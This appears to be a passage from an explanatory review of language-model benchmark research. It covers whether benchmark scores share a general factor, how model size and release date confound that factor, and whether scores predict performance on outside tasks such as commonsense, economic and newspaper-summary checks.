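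Ilić and Gignac expected a general ability with four narrower ones below it, as in a theory of human intelligence, but that structure did not work. Parallel analysis suggested a single factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly (0.81 on an index where they required 0.95). A bifactor model did fit, with every test loading on a general factor and some also loading on a narrower factor for knowledge and reading. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. They also had to let three pairs of tests correlate beyond what the factors predicted. They made these changes after seeing the data, so the exact structure needs checking on other language models.

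In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors in an older and much smaller sample of 29 models tested on 27 HELM tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They interpreted the factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting ordinary text). The three accounted for 82% of the variance and correlated with one another at 0.22 to 0.51. The three-factor solution fit the data poorly, as the researchers expected with so few models, but a second method gave much the same factors.

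The reasoning factor depends heavily on two of the 29 models, both large versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT. They score 3.6 and 3.1 on it, and no other model scores above 1.04. These two account for almost four-fifths of the variation in the reasoning scores. The factor may therefore mostly measure whatever distinguishes them from the others. That could be better reasoning or some other result of how OpenAI trained them.

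Later studies mostly find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a single general factor in the results of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) reports that one principal component explains 75% of the variance across eight tests in Danish. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the first factor explains almost 70% of the variance, but parallel analysis would allow up to three factors.

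The first component is smaller in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, where it explains about half the variance across the wide range of benchmarks behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. A second component gives positive weights to tasks in which a model operates a computer or carries out a long job, and negative weights to video and image questions and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all Claude models, while the five lowest are all from OpenAI. This component is only about as large as random data might produce. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which could make the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

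### Why a common factor need not be one ability

A factor describes differences between models, and it may not correspond to any single ability inside a model. Suppose the five invented models came out a year apart, from A to E. Scores on all four benchmarks would then rise by an average of 8 points a year. Subtracting this trend removes the first component completely, so the general factor in this table reflects only release date. Algebra and geometry still correlate, at 0.48, but every correlation between a mathematics benchmark and a reading benchmark becomes negative.

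Real data contains the same kind of trend. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and the median was almost as high across categories (0.68) as within them (0.79). But it warns that a wide range of release dates raises such correlations. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models released that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any test.

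Psychologists have argued since the early twentieth century about whether correlated test scores reflect a single general ability. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes the statistical pattern in scores from a single capacity that causes it. Godfrey Thomson's sampling theory of 1916 offers another explanation, in which scores correlate because each test draws on many small skills and different tests share some of them. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills and each test depends equally on 60 of them, chosen at random. Two tests then share 36 skills on average, and their scores correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. This is close to the correlations found among benchmarks, although the example assumes no general ability.

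Leaderboards also contain many versions of the same model, because developers fine-tune a base model such as Llama, or merge it with another, and submit the result as a new entry. In the invented table, adding nine copies each of models A and E would raise the correlation between algebra and dialogue from 0.50 to 0.88, while adding nine copies each of B and D would lower it to 0.19. Either set of copies would make the estimate look more precise without adding information. Ilić and Gignac checked for this by repeating their analysis on sets of 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, and the results were very similar. Obvious duplicates are therefore unlikely to explain their factor, but even the smallest set may contain many related models. Its median model had 7.24 billion parameters, roughly the size of Mistral 7B, which many developers have built on.

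Shared formats can have a similar effect. Practice on other multiple-choice questions raised MMLU scores in the experiment described earlier. If some models have had more of this practice than others, their scores will rise together on every benchmark that uses the format.

### Removing the effects of size and date

Researchers can estimate how much of a correlation comes from model size by using a partial correlation:

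r_xy·s = (r_xy − r_xs r_ys) / √((1 − r_xs²)(1 − r_ys²)).

If scores on two benchmarks correlate at 0.64 with each other and at 0.55 with model size, their partial correlation controlling for size is (0.64 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.48. Size would account for the whole correlation if it correlated at 0.80 with both benchmarks.

These figures resemble a real case. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns analysed 4,395 models from a later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. Rank correlations between tasks ranged from 0.11 to 0.93 and averaged 0.64. For each task, Kearns then fitted an S-shaped curve of score against the logarithm of parameter count, and correlated the residuals between tasks. The average correlation fell to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% to 49% of the total variance.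 Model size therefore explains a substantial part of the common pattern, but less than half.

Kearns makes the stronger claim that the general factor is only a proxy for size. In an ordinary factor analysis with five factors, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance and correlated with size. Kearns's preferred model lets size influence the factors and uses scores rescaled to correct for guessing and stretch the scale near the top. Its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. However, a model with the rescaled scores but without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the dominant factor disappeared because of the rescaling, not the control for size. The factors in both models can also correlate with one another, so a general factor could still lie behind them.

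Release date has a similar effect. When Krakauer removed the linear trend over time from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found that adjusting for release date lowered the first factor's share of the shared variance from 74.5% to 59.6% in a set of recent models. A strong common pattern remains in both studies.

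Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as companies have begun to specialise their models. On a set of four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024. The claim needs more data, because the later group has only four models, and with so few, even unrelated scores can easily produce a first component of that size.

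The correlation of 0.48 that remains after controlling for parameter count could understate or overstate the importance of a general ability. If larger models reason better because they are larger, subtracting the effect of size also subtracts real reasoning ability. But parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale, since it ignores how much text a model learned from, so some of the remaining correlation may still reflect scale. In Kearns's data, parameter count accounted for 12 to 52% of the variation in scores on individual tasks.

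### Six structures in *AI Cartography*

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared several possible structures using answers to individual questions instead of total scores. Their data covers more than 4,000 models on the same leaderboard's six benchmarks, which include BIG-Bench Hard, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and IFEval (a test of following instructions). Analysing every question at once was impractical, so they repeatedly sampled questions from each benchmark and combined the results.

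The table shows how well each structure fits the data and predicts answers. Misfit (RMSEA) measures how far the real correlations between questions are from the predicted ones, so lower is better. Prediction (AUC) measures how well the structure separates right answers from wrong ones in data not used to fit it. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

| Structure | Misfit | Prediction |
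|---|---|---|
| One factor per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| A single general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Benchmark factors that depend on a general factor | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Benchmark factors that can correlate freely | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor: a general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Hardy and colleagues chose the ordinary bifactor model for the rest of their work. A model with unrelated benchmark factors predicts answers as well as the bifactor model but doesn't explain the correlations between benchmarks. The most flexible structure has the lowest misfit but predicts much worse, which suggests overfitting. The third structure in the table does almost as well as the bifactor model on both measures, so the evidence against it is slight. The results are good evidence that the benchmarks share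 something, but weaker evidence about how it relates to the narrower factors.

None of the six structures accounts for all the connections between questions. Some pairs remained more closely related than the factors predicted, and all six structures underestimated how strongly questions from different benchmarks are related. The flexible structures still fitted well when the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random, so a benchmark's name is only a partial guide to which questions belong together. Similar wording, overlapping content or the same answer format could also link questions. The error margins discussed earlier assume that questions are independent, so they are too narrow if a model that misses one question is likely to miss several related ones.

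The researchers then examined how each factor varied with model size and instruction training, controlling for who submitted a model and how its developers had trained it. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of 1.05 on the general factor, a very stable result. The factor specific to MMLU-Pro rose by 0.52, while the other five specific factors changed by between −0.08 and 0.13. Training on instructions was associated with a rise of 1.82 on the factor specific to IFEval and a fall of 1.03 on the one specific to MuSR, a set of story-based reasoning problems, though the MuSR estimate was much less reliable. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with only the first of its dimensions rising clearly as pretraining compute increases.

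Ranking the models by the general factor changed the top of the leaderboard considerably. Only one model from the original top 1% stayed in the top 1%, although about 90% of that group stayed in the top 10%. Hardy and colleagues take this as a sign that noise strongly affects the highest ranks. Some models may also have dropped because they had a real strength specific to one benchmark, and the general factor excludes such strengths by design.

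### General ability, or scale and training

The best argument for reading the factor as a general ability is that it appears so consistently. It dominates in English and Danish tests, and Epoch AI's correlations are almost as high between categories of benchmark as within them. Much of the factor remains after controlling for model size and date. Its link with size is compatible with this reading, because size could be what produces the ability. Ilić and Gignac compare the link to findings that animals with more densely packed neurons tend to have greater cognitive abilities. The history of language models also fits, since models that had only learned to predict web text began to outperform specialised systems on many language tasks.

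Ilić and Gignac call the factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement (knowledge and skills acquired in training). Their tests cannot separate the two because the models may have seen the questions before.

The common factor may instead reflect how much computation and training data a developer has put into a model. Companies know which benchmarks customers look at and can train for all of them. A company with more money can improve its mathematics, programming and reading scores separately, and the scores will still correlate. Epoch AI calls this the "contingent" possibility, in contrast to the "deep" possibility that a single underlying ability drives progress on unrelated tasks. It treats the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and computer use and its models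 did not become equally exceptional at advanced mathematics. The opposite effects of instruction training in *AI Cartography* also show that developers can improve some skills without improving all of them.

The data so far supports a position between these two. Size and date leave much of the correlation unexplained, so the factor reflects more than these. But the remainder could come from differences in training data and methods that the studies did not measure, so it is not direct evidence of a single ability.

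Epoch AI suggests checking whether the general factor correlates with scores on an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark that developers have had no reason to train for. A strong correlation would support the deep reading, but it is difficult to know what is unusual for a model whose training data is secret. Haznitrama and colleagues did something similar by adapting three psychological tests, including a search for tokens hidden in boxes and a card-sorting game with changing rules. Scores correlated positively with standard benchmarks, as expected if models have a general ability, though the researchers tested only ten models. The results were also very uneven. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 on the search task when it saw only images, and 0.99 when a text description accompanied them. People given the same record of past moves averaged 0.98.

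Experiments that change the training would be more informative than further correlations. Researchers could train models of the same size on the same amount of text, then give some of them extra material in one field, such as mathematics, and the others an equal amount of ordinary text. If there is a single underlying ability, the first group should also score higher on distant tasks, such as summarising conversations. If the skills are separate, its gains should be limited to mathematics and closely related tasks. Repeating this with several fields and several independently trained base models would show whether the result depends on one kind of data or one family of models. The fine-tuning experiments with near copies of test items had a similar design but measured transfer only to closely related tests.

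## Testing whether scores predict tasks outside the suite

Benchmark scores can share a strong common factor and still be poor predictors of performance on tasks that are not benchmarks. Someone choosing a model wants to know whether the one with the higher score will do better on their own task. This is a question of criterion validity, and researchers can test it directly.

Benchmark articles seldom test whether scores predict performance on tasks outside the suite. In their review of 445 such articles, Bean and colleagues report that 31.2% included a comparison with a more realistic setting, such as comparing a model's score on medical exam questions with how well it supports doctors in practice. However, the reviewers recorded an actual comparison in only 23 cases. In another 119 they noted that the benchmark was itself realistic, and in 308 they found no comparison. Fewer than 10% of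 the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, so most of those 119 can have been only partly realistic. These judgements are also rough. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their average agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Steps in a criterion-validity test

Suppose a newspaper needs a model to check summaries against their source articles and wants to know whether it can choose one by its MultiNLI score. Testing this would take five steps.

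1. Name the outside task and decide how to score it before seeing any results. With enough outside tasks to pick from, some would correlate with MultiNLI by chance.
2. Score the same models on MultiNLI and on a sample of summaries, using enough items to tell the models apart.
3. Compare the two rankings, usually with Spearman's rank correlation, and check whether the same models come out on top. The newspaper will use only one model, so the order near the bottom hardly matters to it.
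4. Control for general capability by checking whether MultiNLI scores still help once the prediction takes account of model size and scores on an unrelated test, such as grammar.
5. Fit a prediction rule to some of the models and test it on others, preferably from different developers. A related test holds out a benchmark and predicts scores on it from scores on the rest.

### Commonsense benchmarks and eight outside tasks

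Gevers and Daelemans ran such a test on 23 open-weight models from six families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used four commonsense benchmarks: WinoGrande (ambiguous references), HellaSwag (likely continuations), Social IQA (motives and reactions) and Physical IQA (everyday uses of objects). Each benchmark also has a repaired version, whose makers removed or reworded doubtful questions.

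The eight outside tasks draw on similar unstated knowledge. The last two columns give R² for predictions of results in a family that the researchers left out of the fit, based on the commonsense scores, model size and scores on other tests. R² is negative when the predictions are worse than always giving the average. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 for each label.

| Outside task | What the model has to work out | Items | R² for accuracy | R² for macro-F1 |
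|---|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | What a mistaken person believes | 192 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| TRIP | Whether a series of physical events is plausible | 100 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Presupposition | What a sentence takes for granted | 201 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| TimeDial | Which time expression fits a dialogue | 60 | above 0 | not used |
| Implicature | What a sentence suggests without stating it | 121 | not above 0 | above 0 |
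| Indirect Requests | Whether a remark is really a request | 64 | not above 0 | above 0 |
| SARC7 | Which kind of sarcasm a text contains | 100 | below 0 | below 0 |
| CEI | What a speaker feels | 31 | below 0 | below 0 |

The scores predicted performance well by both measures only for False Beliefs and TRIP, and modestly for Presupposition. Simple rank correlations were also strongest for False Beliefs and TRIP. On Implicature, several benchmarks had significant negative correlations with macro-F1, so models that did better on those benchmarks tended to do worse on the task.

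The benchmark rankings were poor guides for choosing a model. A model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on an outside task by about six places on average. Ordering the 23 models at random would give an expected difference of 7.7 places, so the benchmarks were only somewhat better than chance. Gevers and Daelemans also compared the top three models on each benchmark with the top three on each task. They divided the number of models in both groups by the number in at least one, which gives 0.2 when one model is shared. The benchmarks' averages ranged from 0.03 to 0.25, compared with about 0.08 for random orders. Someone who shortlisted three models by benchmark score would typically have found at most one of the three best for the task.

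The repaired benchmarks did not predict better than the originals. Three of the four ranked the models in much the same order as the originals, so they had little chance of improving on them. The fourth, WinoWhat, rewords WinoGrande and ranked the models differently, but its correlation with False Beliefs was 0.35, compared with 0.88 for WinoGrande. Rewording may have made the benchmark a fairer test of commonsense while removing something that helped it predict.

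A benchmark's subject did not help identify which tasks its scores would predict either. Across all the pairs, benchmarks and tasks from the same area correlated less strongly than those from different areas. We would expect the opposite if benchmarks measured distinct abilities. If Social IQA measured a distinct social ability, for example, it should predict False Beliefs better than it predicts TRIP.

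### What the controls removed

In the fourth step, Gevers and Daelemans adjusted every correlation for model size, model family and scores on three tests that do not target commonsense: a grammar test, a set of graduate-level science questions, and a set of mathematics and logic questions. After the adjustment, none of the correlations was statistically significant. This is consistent with the benchmarks measuring only broad capability, as is the finding that scores on the mathematics and logic questions also predicted performance on False Beliefs.

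But the study could have missed a real effect. Adjusting for six families normally takes five variables, and size and the control scores add at least two more. With 23 models, a correlation would then have to exceed about 0.5 to be significant, and the threshold would be higher after correcting for the dozens of pairs tested. Some correlations remained large after adjustment, particularly the one between HellaSwag and TRIP. The study therefore doesn't rule out a specific commonsense skill, although it didn't find evidence for one.

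No correlation remained after the controls, yet the scores predicted two tasks for unseen families. One explanation is that the prediction rule could not adjust for family because it had no data on the family it was predicting. Nine of the 23 models are OPT and Pythia models from 2022 and 2023 with no instruction training, and the other 14 are instruction-tuned models from 2024. A benchmark that separates these two groups would help predict any task on which they also differ, even if it could not rank the models within a family.

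The gain on False Beliefs also looks larger than it is. Size and the control tests alone had an R² of about −0.28, which means they predicted accuracy less well than using the average for every prediction would. Adding commonsense scores raised R² by 0.77, but more than a third of that gain only made the predictions as good as using the average.

### Small test sets and old models

Several of the outside tasks have very few items because the researchers removed unclear examples by hand. With CEI's 31 items, an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. Such noise weakens a correlation even if the benchmark is a good predictor:

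observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(V / (V + E)),

where V is the variance of the models' true accuracies on the task and E is the variance due to sampling. If the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points and the sampling error is 9 points, a true correlation of 0.80 would appear as about 0.59. The failure to predict CEI is therefore weak evidence. Noise is a less convincing explanation for Implicature, with 121 items, or for the modest result on Presupposition, which has the most items of all.

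The age of the models and the scoring method also limit the conclusions. All 23 models date from 2022 to 2024, and the researchers scored them by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, so no model could reason in writing before it answered. Sharing this format across tests would normally help one test predict another. Current models mostly produce written answers, often after long reasoning, so their rankings could transfer better or worse.

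A larger study with newer models would be worth doing. Cost is not a strong objection, since Gevers and Daelemans spent $65 running all 23 models.

### Economic benchmarks: two tests that disagree

Zhu examined newer models, using the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. The data covers 421 model configurations on 12 benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one reasoning setting, so the same model can appear more than once. Four of the benchmarks stand in for paid work:

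- GDPval, which rates models by head-to-head comparisons of their work on professional tasks;
- Terminal-Bench v2.1, a set of jobs carried out through a computer's command line;
- τ²-Bench, which tests the use of software tools in conversation with a simulated customer;
- τ³-Banking, a set of banking procedures with many steps.

Only 96 configurations had scores on all 12, and the main results come from these.

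Zhu first tested whether the four economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. After Zhu adjusted for release date, parallel analysis kept only one factor for the whole set of benchmarks, so the economic ones did not form a separate factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks had their highest loadings on the same one, but that factor is not specifically economic. AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that penalises wrong answers, had a loading of 0.69 on it, higher than τ³-Banking (0.54) or τ²-Bench (0.50).

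The second test was predictive. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11, using either their plain average or three factors calculated from them. To keep information from leaking, Zhu recalculated the factors for every split, without the hidden benchmark or the models to be predicted. The comparison was

ΔMSE = MSE(average) − MSE(three factors),

where MSE is the mean squared error. Scores were standardised, so always predicting the mean would give an error of about 1.

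For the economic benchmarks, the three factors reduced the error by 0.037, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055. They explained 80.8% of the variance, compared with 77.1% for the average, which removes about a sixth of the variance the average left unexplained. The reduction was almost the same (0.038) when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model. Release date and size, without any test scores, explained 46%.

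### How both results can hold

Parallel analysis sets a much higher standard for a second dimension than prediction does. The eigenvalues of 12 benchmarks always sum to 12. Before the adjustment for date, the first was 9.53, which left 2.47 for the other 11 together. The second was 0.91, but parallel analysis would have kept it only if it exceeded 1.57, nearly two-thirds of that remainder. A real second dimension can easily fall short of that. In a test of prediction, it needs only to make predictions slightly more accurate, and comparing errors on the same models can detect a small improvement.

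The structural test was about the economic benchmarks in particular, whereas the predictive test can succeed if any part of the set has structure that an average misses. The three factors helped slightly more with the eight other benchmarks than with the economic ones, reducing the error on those eight by 0.048 on average. The two results are consistent if the 12 benchmarks measure more than one thing but do not split into economic and academic tests.

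The predictive result depends on the statistical method. The figures above come from ridge regression, a linear method, and another linear method gave a similar result. With two methods based on decision trees, the three factors predicted less accurately than the plain average did, by 0.23 and 0.18, which is several times larger than the gain with ridge regression.

A likely reason is that the useful information lies in a weighted combination of the factors. The first factor alone explained only 11% of the variance in the economic scores. A linear method can find such a combination directly, while a decision tree has to approximate it by splitting the data on one factor at a time, which is difficult with 96 cases. The linear methods were also more accurate with either kind of input, which is a reason to trust them more. But Zhu's plan did not specify a method, and the choice of three factors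 was not based on a statistical rule. The advantage did hold for two, four and five factors under ridge regression.

Neither test shows whether the economic benchmarks predict paid work. Both use scores from only one leaderboard, and when one economic benchmark was hidden, the other three remained among the predictors. Zhu points out that hiding all four at once would have been a stricter test of whether academic scores predict performance on work-like tasks.

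Predictions that are accurate on average can still mislead someone choosing a particular model. GDPval was the easiest economic benchmark to predict, with 88% of its variance explained. Yet a version of Grok 4.3 that does not reason before answering scored more than one standard deviation above its prediction. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Llama 4 Maverick were among the models that did worse than predicted.

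### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

Other studies give better reason to think that scores carry over. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on common benchmarks such as MMLU, HellaSwag and HumanEval. A scaling law is a fitted rule for how performance changes as models grow, and it usually requires training a series of models. Ruan and colleagues used existing models instead. They reduced each model's benchmark scores to three principal components, which kept about 97% of the variance, and predicted its accuracy on a new task by

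accuracy ≈ σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α),

where S₁ to S₃ are the model's component scores, σ is the S-shaped curve used for the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the β values and α are fitted separately for each task.

Ruan and colleagues usually fitted the curves to 47 weaker models, trained with no more computation than Llama 2 7B, and used them to predict the performance of 30 stronger ones. The tasks included four from BIG-bench (subtraction, multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian) on which earlier researchers had reported sudden jumps in performance. The curves predicted the stronger models' performance accurately, and much better than training computation did. For the two arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues made the test harder by fitting only models below a quarter of the usual computation limit and leaving out GSM8K scores.

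They also published their formulas in May 2024 and later checked them on 20 models released after that, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions for the BIG-bench tasks held up. This is stronger evidence than the original fit because the researchers could not have fitted the formulas to models that did not yet exist.

Ruan and colleagues also tested predictions on two collections of agent tasks, in which a model has to take a series of actions rather than give a short answer. They fitted the curve without the best tenth of the models and then predicted those models' overall scores. The predictions were accurate, although the held-out models scored more than 10 points above the rest, but there were only three: for GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one collection and for GPT-4 on the other. Programming scores carried a large weight in both formulas, so the type of benchmark mattered as well as a model's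 general level.

### Estimating many scores from a few

If results are this predictable, evaluators may not need to run every test in full. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* tests this idea using 65 models' answers to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. The method gives each question a difficulty score and each model scores for one general ability and three narrower ones. It chooses the next question according to how much the answer should improve its predictions, given the model's answers so far. Questions that the model has about an even chance of answering correctly tend to be the most informative.

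After 16 questions, the method predicted a new model's accuracy on 112 tasks the model had not tried, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. After 128 questions, the error was below 6 points. Some of that error is unavoidable because the true scores were estimated from 128 questions per task, and sampling alone could cause an average error of up to about 3.5 points.

Questions also differ greatly in how much computation they need. One from BIG-Bench Extra Hard about faulty tables needs 60 times as much as an MMLU question about world religions. When the researchers adjusted the method to select more questions that needed less computation, it reached an error of 7 points with 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000. They left reasoning models out of the main analysis, though a preliminary check suggested that the results would apply to them too.

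In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) studied newer models using published scores instead of individual answers. They gathered 2,604 scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, less than a quarter of the possible combinations, and found that two dimensions were enough to predict missing scores. Their method predicted a model's other scores from its results on five benchmarks, with a median error of 3.93 points.

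That figure is probably optimistic, because the researchers picked the five benchmarks using the same table of scores. In a more realistic test, they predicted scores for 27 newly released models, using only data from before each model's release. With five known scores per model, the median error was 4.83 points. The table also mixes developers' own results with independent ones, obtained with different prompts and settings. The method therefore predicts the score someone is likely to publish, which may differ from the result of a controlled test.

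As in the earlier predictions within BIG-bench, both methods need other models' results on a task before they can predict a new model's score. The newspaper would first have to run some models on its own summaries, but perhaps not many, since Ruan and colleagues got nearly the same curves from 12 well-chosen models as from all 47.

### Why some predictions succeed and others fail

These results differ partly because the studies define success differently. Predictions with a small average error can still put models with similar scores in the wrong order. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that their predictions preserved 92.1% of pairwise rankings, but only when they allowed a margin of five points in the true scores. Gevers and Daelemans looked at exact ranks, including the top three, which is a much stricter test.

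The correlation between predicted and actual scores also depends on how much the models differ in ability. Suppose a benchmark predicts an outside score with a typical error of 5 points. If the models' predicted scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation is 20/√(20² + 5²), or 0.97. If the standard deviation is only 3 points, the same error gives a correlation of 0.51. Ruan and colleagues covered models from nearly useless to very strong, whereas a buyer usually compares a few of similar ability.

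In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained nine models with 240 million parameters and nine with 1 billion, using a different mixture of text for each model within a size. They then tested whether a model's score on a benchmark before fine-tuning predicted its score on the same benchmark afterwards. Across 20 benchmarks, the average correlation was 0.49 for the smaller models and 0.59 for the larger ones. It was below 0.3 at both sizes for the SuperGLUE tasks WiC and MultiRC, and −0.34 at the smaller size for MultiNLI. Each correlation is very uncertain because it is based on only nine models, and models this small may be close to guessing on some tasks. The averages still suggest that prediction is much harder among models of the same size than among models of different sizes.

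The result also depends on which outside task is chosen. ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, is among the five benchmarks that Zeng and Papailiopoulos found most useful together for predicting other scores. But *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) reports that models with higher ARC-AGI scores did not necessarily do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Votes are closer to ordinary use than exam questions are, but voters may also favour a pleasant style. For the newspaper, a better outcome to predict would be the number of errors its editors find in summaries the model has approved.
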